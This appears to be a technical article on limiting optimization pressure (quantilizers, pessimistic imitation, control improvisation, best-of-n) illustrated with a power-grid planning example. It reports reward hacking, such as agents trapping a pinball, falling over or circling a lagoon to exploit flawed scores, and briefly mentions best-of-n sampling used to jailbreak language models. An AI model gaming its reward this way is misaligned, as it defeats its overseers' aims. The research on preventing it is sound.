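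Two of the same researchers are much less worried about imitation without the optimizer. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced system trained only to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction, and rebut six arguments to the contrary. The two positions are consistent because the twin hypotheses are rare in a plain draw and become dangerous when an optimizer searches for them.

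### Mixtures that require agreement

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian average with a pessimistic imitator, which keeps the hypotheses with substantial weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three hypotheses give a sensible plan probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the imitator gives it 0.4. If they give a harmful plan 0, 0.001 and 0.02, the imitator gives it 0. The probabilities now add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

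If the true description of the trusted people is among the hypotheses the imitator keeps, it gives no action more probability than those people would. A KL budget relative to this imitator is then at least as strict as one relative to the people. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proved that the imitator's requests for help quickly become rarer. However, nobody knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse using several trained models as the hypotheses, as a shortcut, where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant hypotheses.

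The same idea helps when the trusted policies are separate AI models and one may be bad. Kalai and colleagues consider giving each output a probability proportional to the median of its probabilities under three models. The overlap of two safe models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. The risk of a draw from the median distribution is at most the sum of the safe models' risks divided by their overlap. If two safe models each have a risk of 0.01% and their overlap is 0.2, the risk is at most 0.1%, whatever the third model does.

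Nobody knows how to sample from the median efficiently, so Kalai and colleagues built their R-round algorithm instead. Overlap is a harder problem because two harmless language models may rarely give similar probabilities to the same long text, and the overlap can shrink exponentially with length. Short, constrained outputs are more likely to overlap, so an operator might ask the models to choose from a fixed menu of grid plans. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the algorithm to learn from failed attempts and exclude models that look unsafe on a given task, and claims to prove that users can control the risk threshold.

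### Options with no probability

The support of a distribution is the set of options to which it gives more than zero probability. A random draw, a quantilizer and a policy with finite KL divergence from the base distribution never choose anything outside the base distribution's support. If the operator draws only from plans that people have run, a plan that nobody has run can't be chosen, however well it scores. This protection doesn't depend on r or on the accuracy of the score. A language model typically gives every text some probability, so its support excludes nothing and the verifier has to rule options out.

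The support also excludes every improvement that nobody has tried. Even within the support, the ratio bound limits good plans as much as bad ones. A plan with a base probability of one in a million has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance under a rule with t = 100. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives the example of a single draw from a model of a good person, which is very unlikely to take over the world but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Cohen and colleagues accept a similar limit for their proposal, which they expect to allow decently superhuman performance but not the best an AI could achieve.

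An operator who wants new plans can widen the support by mixing in uniform draws from the verified set. Suppose a model of human operators has a residual risk of 1 in 100,000 and a uniform draw has a residual risk of 1 in 10,000. Taking 90% of draws from the model and 10% from the uniform distribution gives a residual risk of 1.9 in 100,000, nearly double the model's own. If 5,000 of the 100,000 verified plans are good ones that no operator would propose, they have a combined base probability of 0.5% under this mixture. A rule with t = 100 could choose one of them up to half the time while keeping the risk of hidden harm to at most 0.19%.

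## Drawing options from the verified set in practice

After choosing a base distribution, an operator still has to draw from the verified set. Usually the operator has no list of that set, only a verifier that accepts or rejects one option at a time.

### Rejection sampling

The simplest method, rejection sampling, is to draw an option from the base distribution, run the verifier on it, and start again if it fails. Each attempt produces a given verified option x with its base probability p₀(x), and produces some verified option with probability s, the pass rate, so a successful attempt produces x with probability p₀(x)/s. This is exactly the base distribution restricted to the verified set, so the risk of the draw is the residual risk r. The operator does not need to know how the verifier works.

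Getting one verified option takes 1/s attempts on average. In the grid example that is 10, and 44 attempts are enough 99% of the time. If s is one in a billion and each check takes a second, getting one option takes about 32 years on average. Rates this low can easily occur. For example, a weekly plan made of seven daily plans passes less than one time in a billion if each day passes independently 1 time in 20, since 20^7 is about 1.3 billion.

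The operator could instead redraw one day at a time, which takes about 140 attempts. This gives the right distribution if the days are independent, but a plan that empties the batteries on Monday limits what can happen on Tuesday. Suppose two Monday plans are equally likely, and that only one verified week begins with the first while 99 equally likely ones begin with the second. Redrawing whole weeks gives the lone week a probability of 1%, but redrawing day by day gives it 50%, because the operator commits to Monday's plan before finding out how few ways there are to continue. If that week does hidden harm, redrawing day by day makes the harm 50 times as likely.

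### Sampling the solutions of a formula

Engineers can sometimes write the world model and the specification as one Boolean formula over the bits that encode a plan. The verified plans are then the formula's satisfying assignments, or solutions, and a SAT solver (a program that searches for such solutions) can find them even when they are one in a billion. But the solver returns whichever solution its search reaches first. Giving it a random seed is fast but can produce a highly skewed distribution, according to Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2014), in *Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator*. They wanted random inputs for testing chip designs, and built a sampler called UniGen, which works as follows:

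1. UniGen asks the solver for up to about 60 solutions. If the formula has no more than that, it picks one of them at random and stops.
2. Otherwise it estimates the number of solutions, usually to within a factor of 1.8.
3. It adds random parity constraints. Each constraint covers about half of the variables, chosen at random, and requires the number of ones among them to be odd or even, as decided by a coin flip. Each constraint removes about half of the solutions, and UniGen adds enough of them to leave between about 26 and 62.
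4. The solver lists all the remaining solutions, and UniGen picks one at random. If it can't get a group of the right size after a few tries, it returns nothing.

For the grid's 100,000 verified plans, 11 parity constraints would leave about 49.

The group sizes above are for the tolerance Chakraborty and colleagues used in their experiments. At that tolerance, UniGen gives no solution more than about 7 times its uniform probability, and it succeeds at least 62% of the time. If an operator retries after each failure, the factor must be divided by the success rate, so it could reach 7/0.62, or about 11. In the grid, the guaranteed limit on the risk of a random draw rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%, and the limit for a rule with t = 100 rises from 1% to about 11%. UniGen did much better than its guarantees in the experiments. Over 4 million samples from a formula with 16,384 solutions, its output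 was almost indistinguishable from a truly uniform sampler's, and it rarely failed on any of the test formulas.

UniGen took about 13 minutes per solution on a formula with 486,193 variables, for which an earlier sampler produced no solutions in 20 hours. It could do this because 31 of the variables determined all the others, so the parity constraints only had to cover those 31. A grid plan has a similar structure, since the settings of batteries and heat pumps determine the flows on every line. But a realistic plan would have thousands of free bits rather than 31.

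No known method is fast for every formula. *Algorithms for the Diverse-k-SAT problem* (2024) notes that an algorithm that counts solutions can also sample them uniformly. The best approximate counting method it cites for 3-SAT, in which each clause has three variables, takes about 1.514^n steps for n variables, or about 10^18 steps for 100 variables. *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (2026) gives a sampler with nearly linear expected cost for some randomly generated formulas. It has a different kind of guarantee, a limit δ on the total variation distance between the sampler and the uniform distribution. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any set of solutions. A random draw then has a risk of at most r + δ, and a rule with ratio bound t has a risk of at most t × (r + δ). So δ has to be well below r, which the operator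 may know only roughly.

Some newer samplers give up the guarantee of approximate uniformity. According to *DEMOTIC* (2025), UniGen3 keeps it, while CMSGen and QuickSampler favour speed. With a skewed sampler, a chip tester may miss a bug, and a grid operator no longer has a ratio bound.

### Markov chains

A Markov chain sampler starts from one verified plan and makes a small random change, such as shifting the charging of one battery by half an hour. If the new plan passes the verifier, the sampler moves to it. Otherwise it stays where it is. If each change is as likely as its reverse, the chain eventually visits all the plans it can reach equally often. For a base distribution that is not uniform, the sampler accepts a move to a less likely plan only with probability p₀(new)/p₀(old). Each step needs only one check, even when verified plans are rare.

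It is hard to know when to stop the chain. It must run until its starting point has almost no effect on the result, and this mixing time can be enormous. Chakraborty and colleagues write that convergence is often impractically slow, and that most of the adaptations made for chip testing lose the guarantee of uniformity. Some verified plans may also be unreachable, because every path of small changes to them passes through plans that overload a line. Suppose the chain starts in an isolated cluster of 50 verified plans, one of which is harmful. It then returns a harmful plan 2% of the time, compared with 0.01% for a true random draw, and running it longer doesn't help. Whoever picks the starting plan also picks the cluster, so a chain that starts from the plan with the highest savings is a poor substitute for a random draw.

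### Maximum-entropy policies

Many systems choose their actions one at a time, so a random policy makes a random choice at each step. *Entropy-Regularized Stochastic Games* (2019) states that, with no other constraints, the policy with the most entropy picks every action with equal probability, whatever has happened before. With a safety specification, choosing equally among the actions that are still safe distorts the distribution in the same way as redrawing the grid plan day by day. If the environment is predictable, the policy can correct this by taking action a after a partial plan h with probability N(ha)/N(h), where N(h) is the number of verified plans that begin with h. In the Monday example, it then takes the first plan 1% of the time, and every verified week is equally likely.

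If the weather is uncertain, the policy can't condition on events that haven't happened yet. *Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation* (2021) therefore measures randomness by causal entropy, the sum of each action's uncertainty given only what the system has observed so far.

High entropy is weaker protection than a cap on each plan's probability, just as a small KL divergence is weaker than a bound on the probability ratio. If one of the 100,000 verified plans has a probability of 10% and the rest is spread evenly over the others, the distribution still has 93% of the maximum entropy.

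### Control improvisation

Control improvisation puts the cap into the problem itself. The idea grew out of software that improvises jazz melodies, which should follow the rules of the style, usually resemble a reference tune, and vary from one run to the next. Fremont, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Control Improvisation*, extended a 2015 conference paper written with David Wessel. They define the task as building an improviser, a random algorithm whose outputs satisfy three constraints:

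- Hard constraint: every output belongs to a set I.
- Soft constraint: the output belongs to a smaller set A, inside I, with probability at least 1 − ε.
- Randomness: every member of I has a probability of at least λ and at most ρ.

Suppose that in the grid, I is the verified set, A is the 1,000 verified plans with the highest savings, ε is 10%, λ is zero and ρ is 0.1%. A uniform draw gives each verified plan a probability of 0.001%, so capping each plan at ρ = 0.1% is the same as a ratio bound of t = 100. The risk of hidden harm is therefore at most 1%, as for the 1% quantilizer. For safety, λ should stay at zero, since a positive floor forces the improviser to choose harmful plans some of the time. A positive floor is useful in software testing, where every test should have some chance of running.

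An improviser exists exactly when three inequalities hold:

1/ρ ≤ |I| ≤ 1/λ, |A| ≥ (1 − ε)/ρ, and |I| − |A| ≤ ε/λ

If λ is zero, 1/λ and ε/λ are taken to be infinite. If no output can have a probability above ρ, it takes at least 1/ρ outputs for the probabilities to add up to 1, and at least (1 − ε)/ρ members of A for a total of 1 − ε. Similar sums with λ give the other limits. In the grid, A needs at least 900 members and has 1,000.

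Fremont and colleagues illustrate this with strings of three bits that never have two ones in a row. There are five, and three differ from 001 in at most one place. If each string's probability is capped at 1/4, an improviser can't always choose from those three, because their probabilities would add up to at most 3/4. If ε is 1/4, it can flip a biased coin to choose evenly from the three strings 75% of the time and evenly from the other two the rest of the time. Whenever the inequalities hold, a biased coin and two lists like these are enough.

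*Randomized Synthesis for Diversity and Cost Constraints with Control Improvisation* (Gittis, Vin and Fremont, 2022) brings the problem closer to real plans by replacing the soft constraint with a limit on expected cost, so that a very costly output counts for more than a slightly costly one. It also limits the probability of each label, a feature of the output that the designer chooses. If a patrol robot has a million paths through a large room and a thousand through a small one, a uniform draw over paths enters the large room 99.9% of the time. Labelling each path by its room and limiting the probability of each label can correct this. Labelling grid plans by their physical effects would work the same way.

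In the reactive version, the system alternates moves with an environment that may be hostile, and the constraints must hold whatever the environment does. Fremont and Seshia (2018), in *Reactive Control Improvisation*, applied it to a surveillance drone on a 7-by-7 map. The drone had to visit four locations within 30 moves without colliding with a second drone, and had to avoid visiting any location twice with probability at least 3/4. Their algorithm found the smallest achievable cap on the probability of any one sequence of moves, about 2.2 × 10^−12, or 1 in 450 billion. They then flew the routes in a simulator with a real autopilot program. The goal was to make the drone unpredictable to an enemy, but the same cap would limit the probability of any one route with a harm that nobody had specified.

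### What control improvisation costs to compute

Because outputs have a maximum length, I is finite, and a computer can always decide whether an improviser exists by listing the outputs. Whether it can decide efficiently depends on how the constraints are written. Deterministic finite automata read an output one symbol at a time with fixed memory. If they check both constraints, the time needed is polynomial in the size of the problem. For nondeterministic automata, the problem is #P-hard, at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary Boolean formula. Allowing any number of soft constraints, such as savings, emissions and noise, makes it #P-hard even for deterministic automata.

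For constraints written as Boolean formulas, Fremont and colleagues give an approximate method based on a SAT solver. It always meets the hard constraint and stays within the ε limit, but it can exceed the cap by a factor of up to (1 + ε)(1 + τ), where τ is the tolerance of the underlying sampler. The sampler that works on large formulas needs τ above 6.84, so with ε = 10% the guaranteed cap is at least 8.6 times the one requested.

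The reactive version can also be solved in polynomial time when the specification is a deterministic automaton. When the specification is written in temporal logic, a common language for stating how events must unfold over time, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which is probably harder than #P-hard. Fremont and Seshia show that, for each type of specification they studied, adding the randomness requirement makes the problem no harder in these terms than finding a strategy without it.

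These algorithms need constraints they can break into parts, and a world model of a national grid, with continuous flows and uncertain weather, may not provide them. Rejection sampling works with any verifier, so raising the pass rate is often more practical. An operator can do this by training the generator to propose plans that pass, but the training changes the base distribution, so r then needs new reviews.

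### When the verifier makes mistakes

So far, an accepted option always meets the specification. A proof checker comes close to this, but a verifier that only estimates or tests can accept options that violate the specification. Let v be the share of candidates that violate it, α the probability that the verifier accepts one of these, and β the probability that it accepts a candidate that meets the specification. Then

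chance that an accepted option violates the specification = vα / (vα + (1 − v)β)

Suppose v is 1 in 10,000 and α is 1%. If β is 10%, the chance is about 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the risk with no verifier. If β is 0.1%, it is about 1 in 1,000, ten times the risk with no verifier. As with hidden harm, the verifier helps only if bad options pass less often than good ones, which here means α is below β. The formula covers only the risk of accepting a plan that violates the specification, and hidden harm is an additional risk.

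Drawing more candidates does not reduce this chance, because every accepted option carries it. Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that when a system picks at random among the accepted candidates, drawing more raises its success rate only up to the share of accepted candidates that are correct.

Allowing more attempts can make results worse, because tasks differ in difficulty. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write up to 200 programs for each coding task. They accepted the first program that passed a basic set of tests, then checked it against a much larger set. As the limit on attempts rose, accepted programs were wrong more often. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later acceptances came mostly from hard tasks, where wrong programs were more likely to pass the basic tests.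 When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown.

The same thing could happen in the grid. In an unusually cold week, 99% of the candidates might violate the specification. With α = 1% and β = 10%, an accepted plan would be bad about 91% of the time, and it would take 92 attempts on average to get one. A long run of rejections is therefore a warning sign. An operator who stops after 44 attempts and uses a plan made by people would need that fallback in 1% of ordinary weeks and about 62% of weeks like the cold one.

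### Resubmitting the same candidate

If the verifier's errors vary from one run to the next, submitting the same candidate repeatedly is worse than drawing new ones. A plan that violates the specification and has a 1% chance of acceptance each time gets through within 100 submissions about 63% of the time and within 460 about 99% of the time. If the operator resubmits every candidate until it passes, the verifier filters out nothing. With β = 10%, the chance of a bad plan then rises from 1 in 100,000 back to 1 in 10,000. In reality the chance would probably be higher, because people are most likely to resubmit a plan that promises large savings, and those savings may come from breaking a limit.

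The remedy is to check each candidate once and record the result, or to make the verifier's random choices depend only on the candidate, so that a second submission gives the same answer. An operator can also run several checks and require a majority, but this works well only if their errors are independent. With three independent checks, α falls from 1% to 0.03% and β from 10% to 2.8%, improving the ratio of α to β about ninefold. Real checks often make the same errors. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of maths problems fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges. On those problems, taking a majority of repeated judgments lowered the ceiling on accuracy because it increased wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones. It did not lower the ceiling on a set of science questions.

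## Drawing from the top fraction: quantilizers

A random draw from the verified set doesn't use the score, while a quantilizer uses it up to a fixed limit by drawing only from the top fraction q. LessWrong's *Quantilization* dates Jessica Taylor's post on the main theorem to September 2015 and describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### The threshold and the tie rule

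Let p(x) be the probability that a random draw from the verified set gives option x. The threshold M is the lowest score such that the options scoring above M have a combined probability of at most q. Carey then defines the quantilizer's probabilities:

- An option above M gets p(x)/q.
- An option below M gets 0.
- The borderline option at M gets whatever probability is left. If several options have the same score, their order is arbitrary.

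In the grid, each verified plan has a base probability of 0.001%, so a 1% quantilizer gives 0.1% to each plan above the threshold. Suppose 990 plans save more than £460,000 and another 30 save exactly £460,000. The 990 plans get 99% of the probability in total, so ten of the 30 tied plans get 0.1% each and the other 20 get nothing.

It is better to share the last 1% among all 30 tied plans, especially when the score is coarse. Suppose the forecast rounds so heavily that 5,000 plans share the top score. Breaking the tie with an arbitrary order picks 1,000 of them and gives whoever sets the order a lot of influence. Sharing the probability among all 5,000 gives the same average score, but makes each plan 20 times as likely as it would be in a random draw, instead of 100 times. This lowers the limit on the risk of hidden harm from 1% to 0.2%.

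### What Taylor proved

A quantilizer's ratio bound is 1/q. Each option above the threshold gets exactly p(x)/q. If these options have a combined base probability of A, the options at the threshold share the remaining 1 − A/q, or (q − A)/q. By the definition of M, the options at the threshold have a combined base probability of at least q − A, so if they share in proportion to p(x), none gets more than p(x)/q.

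The expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of a random draw. In the grid, the 1% quantilizer's risk of choosing a harmful plan reaches its 1% limit only if all ten harmful plans are in the pool. If only three are, the risk is 0.3%.

Taylor also proved that no rule with the same ratio bound has a higher expected score. Let Q(x) be the quantilizer's probabilities, U(x) the score, and w(x) the probabilities under any other rule that gives no option more than p(x)/q. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting M from every score doesn't change the difference between the two rules:

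Σ (Q(x) − w(x)) U(x) = Σ (Q(x) − w(x)) (U(x) − M)

No term on the right is negative. Above M, the quantilizer gives each option the most probability the cap allows, so both factors are at least zero. Below M, it gives options no probability, so neither factor is positive and their product is at least zero. At M, the second factor is zero. The quantilizer's expected score is therefore at least as high as the other rule's.

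Carey also restates a converse result that a rule making some option t times as likely can't have a better guarantee than a quantilizer with q = 1/t, because all the hidden harm could come from that option.

These theorems concern the worst case, and another rule may do less harm in a particular case. Suppose all ten harmful plans rank among the 100 best by savings. An operator who skips those 100 and draws from the next 1,000 has the same ratio bound of 100 and no risk of harm. If the harmful plans rank just below the top 100, this operator has the full 1% risk and a lower score. Skipping the top is a bet on where the harmful plans rank, and may well be a good one if the operator suspects that the largest savings come from shortcuts.

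### Choosing q

Let G(q) be the average score of the pool, and k the average hidden cost of a random draw, in the same units as the score. If hidden effects are never positive, the value that a quantilizer guarantees is

G(q) − k/q

A smaller q raises the average score, but it also multiplies the possible hidden cost.

Suppose a plan's score is how much it saves relative to the operator's existing plan, and the verified plans save £100,000 a week on average. The savings follow an exponential distribution, which starts at zero and has a long upper tail, so each tenfold cut in the pool adds about £230,000 to its average. Suppose the operator also values the damage from each harmful plan at £20 million. With r at 1 in 10,000, k is £2,000.

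| q | Plans in the pool | Average saving | Worst-case hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100,000 | £100,000 | £2,000 | £98,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | £330,000 | £20,000 | £310,000 |
| 2% | 2,000 | £491,000 | £100,000 | £391,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | £561,000 | £200,000 | £361,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 | £791,000 | £2,000,000 | −£1,209,000 |

The best choice is 2%, which can be found by repeatedly dropping the lowest-scoring plan as long as its score is below the pool's guaranteed value. In the worst case, all the harmful plans stay in the pool however small it gets, so dropping any other plan removes only that plan's score, which raises the guaranteed value if the score was below it. At q = 2%, the lowest saving in the pool is £391,000, the same as the guaranteed value.

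Pure imitation, with q = 1, is best when even the lowest-scoring plan is worth keeping in the pool, which happens when k is at least the average score minus the lowest score. If every verified plan saved between £99,000 and £101,000, narrowing the pool could gain at most £1,000 and would multiply a hidden cost of £2,000, so a plain random draw would be best. In the table's example, imitation is best only if k is £100,000 or more, but its guaranteed value is then zero or less, so the operator should run the existing plan. At the other extreme, the guarantee eventually collapses as q shrinks, as long as k is above zero.

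The operator doesn't know k, and has to use an upper limit estimated from reviews. With 1,000 clean reviews, r could be as high as 0.3%, so k could be £60,000. The best q is then 60%, with a guaranteed value of about £51,000 a week. With 30,000 clean reviews, the limit on r falls to 0.01%, and the operator can use the 2% quantilizer. The extra 29,000 reviews would take one person nearly three years, but they raise the guaranteed value by £340,000 a week.

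This calculation also needs an estimate of the size of the harm, which reviews that find nothing don't provide. If one plan could do £1 billion of damage, k is much larger than the table assumes. MIRI mentions the related weakness that quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. In such settings even a random draw can have a large k, which pushes q back toward 1.

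The operator can also test the score directly by drawing plans from the base distribution, working out each plan's true value, and measuring how much the score overstates it on average. Statistical learning theory can turn this measurement into a generalization bound, which limits the average error on new plans from the same distribution. That limit replaces k, so the operator can set q from evidence instead of by feel.

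If the operator knows only a limit on the average error, a quantilizer has the best worst case. If the operator also has a model of how uncertain each plan's score is, a different rule may be best, and it may exclude the very top plans because their scores are too noisy. A small q needs very good evidence, because cutting q from 10% to 0.1% without raising the worst-case loss requires an error limit 100 times smaller. Without that evidence q has to stay large, and operators will be tempted to override a rule that holds back so much performance.

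### When hidden effects can be good

The guarantee so far assumes that hidden effects are never positive. If they can be positive up to a ceiling, as Carey allows, it weakens, but the quantilizer still has the best available guarantee.

The answer changes if hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not. Suppose no grid plan can do more than £300,000 of hidden damage. The top plan saves about £1.2 million, so the maximizer is guaranteed at least £900,000. A 1% quantilizer is guaranteed only £261,000 on average, which is its average saving of £561,000 minus the full £300,000. Every plan in its pool could do the maximum damage, while hidden benefits in plans outside the pool keep the overall average up.

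If the limit on damage is £2 million instead, the maximizer could lose £800,000 and a random draw is best. Carey proves that, in this setting, any rule's guarantee is at most a weighted average of the maximizer's and the random draw's, so one of those two always has the best guarantee. If neither harms nor benefits have a limit, only the random draw has any guarantee.

A weekly plan for batteries and heat pumps could hurt many people, but it is unlikely to bring large benefits that nobody listed, so a ceiling near zero on unlisted benefits is a reasonable assumption for the grid. It is much less reasonable for an AI that proposes medical research, where unlisted benefits could be the largest effects.

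### Tests on three simulated tasks

The table sets out the flawed scores in Carey's three simulated tasks and what the optimizer, a reinforcement learning agent, did to maximize them.

| Task | Human runs | Score given to the agent | True performance | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
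| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

For each q, Carey trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction q of the human runs. In the description of the method, q ranges from 12.5% to 50%, but the plotted results use 50%, 25%, 10% and 1%. The plotted values are probably right, because the discussion of the results also refers to 1%.

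The quantilizers beat the optimizer in all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation of all the runs only in Hopper, at q = 1%. Larger values of q helped little there. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is true for the optimizer but not for imitation.

According to the theory, the quantilizer should have done best in Pinball, the only task where it had a guarantee, because hidden effects there could never be positive. Carey suggests that quantilization may help outside the theory's conditions when the flawed score is fairly close to the true one. Hopper fits this, since among the human runs a greater forward lean went with better performance. The score became a terrible guide only beyond the range of what people did. In Pinball, a smaller q didn't even lead to clearly higher game scores, perhaps because a network can't learn much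 from a handful of games.

None of the trained networks has a ratio bound in the strict sense, because a network that imitates the top runs can make moves that appear in none of them, whereas a quantilizer draws from the runs themselves. The experiments are therefore better evidence about imitating good examples than about Taylor's theorems.

### Corrupted rewards

Everitt and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study an agent similar to a quantilizer. It explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from the states with an observed reward of at least δ, goes to it and stays there. The minimum reward is fixed, but the number of states that meet it varies. If only one state does, the agent always chooses it, and randomness gives no protection.

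Their guarantee needs good states to be common. Suppose a share κ of the states is corrupt, and that for every δ between 0 and 1, at least a share 1 − δ of the states has a true reward of δ or more. The pool then contains at least a share 1 − δ of all states, so at most κ/(1 − δ) of the pool is corrupt. Even if corrupt states are worth nothing, the agent's average true reward is at least

δ × (1 − κ/(1 − δ))

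This lower bound is highest at δ = 1 − √κ, where it equals (1 − √κ)². If 0.1% of the states are corrupt (κ = 0.001), the agent gets at least about 94% of the maximum reward. In the same setting, an agent that maximizes the observed reward can end up with almost none.

They tested this on a map of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. The map also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The comparison agents were Q-learning, which learns the value of each action and usually takes the best, and a softmax version, which takes better actions more often but not always. Each agent ran 100 times, for a million steps each time. The table gives the average true reward, and its last row is the calculated reward for an even draw among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

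| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Random choice, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Random choice, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Random choice, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Even draw (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The random-choice agents came close to the even draw with two or four goal tiles. With one goal tile, the agents with δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.8 did far worse than an even draw, although all three values of δ tested admit the same two tiles. Everitt and colleagues report only that the best δ varied with the number of goal tiles. The recommended δ for this map under the theory is 0.8. That value gave the worst result of the three with one goal tile and the best with four. The theory assumes that at least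 half the states have a true reward of at least 0.5, but at most four of the 25 tiles did.

The softmax result shows that randomness alone doesn't keep an agent out of corrupt states. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which one action leads to an honest state and all the others to a corrupt one that looks slightly better. With many actions, an agent that randomizes over actions nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while an agent that randomizes over the two states ends up there half the time. Randomizing over policies can fail in the same way if most of the high-scoring policies earn their reward from the same corrupt state.

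Everitt and colleagues also discuss a boat-racing game in which an AI earned points by circling in a lagoon and never finished the race. Circling scored about 20% more than winning. They estimate that a quantilizer would have to give up only about 20% of the score to draw from a large range of winning strategies.

Their agent is not practical. They describe it as extremely inefficient in data, memory and computation. It also has to visit every state, including the corrupt ones, before it chooses. That is harmless on a map of 25 tiles, but on a real power grid it would put people in hospital, so a grid operator would have to score the plans in simulation.

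### Building a quantilizer from samples

Neither test used a language model, but current language models make a quantilizer fairly easy to build because they can produce any number of samples from the same distribution. The operator draws n verified plans independently, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the best m.

The ratio bound of this procedure is n/m. Each of the n samples is plan x with probability p(x), and the procedure picks any particular sample with probability at most 1/m. Summed over the n samples, the chance of ending up with x is at most n × p(x)/m. The procedure works without knowing the threshold or what fraction of all plans lies above it.

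Picking from the best 100 of 10,000 plans gives a ratio bound of 100, and so does picking from the best 2 of 200. Using the savings in the earlier table, the average is about £560,000 for the larger sample and about £538,000 for the smaller one. With a pass rate of 10%, the smaller sample takes about 2,000 attempts instead of 100,000, so it is usually the better choice.

The bound requires independent samples. A generator that refines its earlier proposals is no longer drawing from the base distribution, even if each plan looks ordinary.

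### A maximizer with a short output

One objection is that a quantilizer is only a maximizer with a limit on the length of its output. With n bits, a system can pick one of 2^n options. According to the objection, a q-quantilizer scores about as well as a maximizer that must specify its choice in log₂(1/q) bits, which is about 6.6 bits for q = 1%. Many researchers doubt the long-standing proposal to control a powerful AI by restricting its output. If quantilizers amount to the same thing, the same doubts should apply to them.

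The argument also works in reverse. Suppose someone draws a long list of options from the base distribution, using a pseudorandom generator that anyone can rerun. About one in every 1/q entries is in the top fraction q. A maximizer can therefore match the quantilizer by giving the position of such an entry, which takes about log₂(1/q) bits, plus a few for the instruction to look it up.

If the base distribution favours short descriptions, the best option describable in n bits has a probability within a constant factor of 2^−n. A quantilizer with q just below that probability draws only options that score at least as well as that option.

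This is a good argument about scores. It shows that log₂(1/q) is a fair measure of how hard a quantilizer optimizes, and that a quantilizer with q = 2^−100 is a strong optimizer. It also shows that the result depends heavily on the base distribution. For example, if the base distribution is random computer programs, a quantilizer with a small q will find a dangerous program that happens to be short.

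The argument doesn't carry over to harm as easily, because the equivalence holds only up to a constant number of bits, and each extra bit doubles the ratio bound. If the constant is ten bits, a 1% limit on the risk becomes a limit above 1,000%, which rules nothing out.

The risk also depends on which options have short descriptions. Suppose a maximizer may choose among 100 plans drawn at random from the verified set. The chance that the list contains a harmful plan is about 1%, so the maximizer's risk is at most 1%, the same bound as for the 1% quantilizer. If the list instead contains the 100 plans with the highest savings, the maximizer's output is just as short, but if one of the ten harmful plans has the highest savings, the maximizer always chooses it.

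A short output is therefore safe only if harmful options rarely get short descriptions. A quantilizer with a good base distribution meets this condition because it takes log₂(1/p(x)) bits to describe an option x, so the less likely people are to do something, the longer its description. Ordinary text doesn't assign lengths this way, so a harmful instruction such as "switch off the heat pumps" can be very short.

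## Taking the best of n draws

Best-of-n draws n verified options from the base distribution and takes the one with the highest score. Of the ways to build something like a quantilizer from samples, it takes the least compute, and its pool holds only the top-scoring option. Developers use it widely with language models, where the score usually comes from a reward model, a program trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer.

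### The limit on the risk

Best-of-n can do hidden harm only if at least one of the n draws is harmful. With independent draws, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − r)^n, which is at most n × r. In the grid, where r is 1 in 10,000, this chance is 1.0% for n = 100, 9.5% for n = 1,000 and 63% for n = 10,000. If the harmful plans outscore all the others, best-of-n picks a harmful plan whenever it draws one, so its chance of doing hidden harm equals these figures.

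Picking at random from the best m of n samples gives each option x a probability of at most n/m × p(x), where p(x) is its probability in a single draw. Best-of-n is the case m = 1, so the limit is n × p(x), and the worst case is the same as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution. Let F(x) be the probability that one draw scores no higher than x, and G(x) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two options have the same score, best-of-n returns x with probability

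F(x)^n − G(x)^n

When each option is unlikely to be drawn, taking the best of n draws makes an option that outscores a share u of the distribution about n × u^(n−1) times as likely to be chosen as in a single random draw. With n = 100, the plan with the highest savings becomes about 100 times as likely, a plan at the edge of the top 1% about 37 times, and a plan at the edge of the top 5% about 0.6 times.

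Attackers use the same rule to break language models' safety training. Beirami and colleagues cite work that does this by drawing many answers and keeping the most harmful one. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, 10,000 draws will include at least one about 63% of the time.

### Best of 100 against the top 1%

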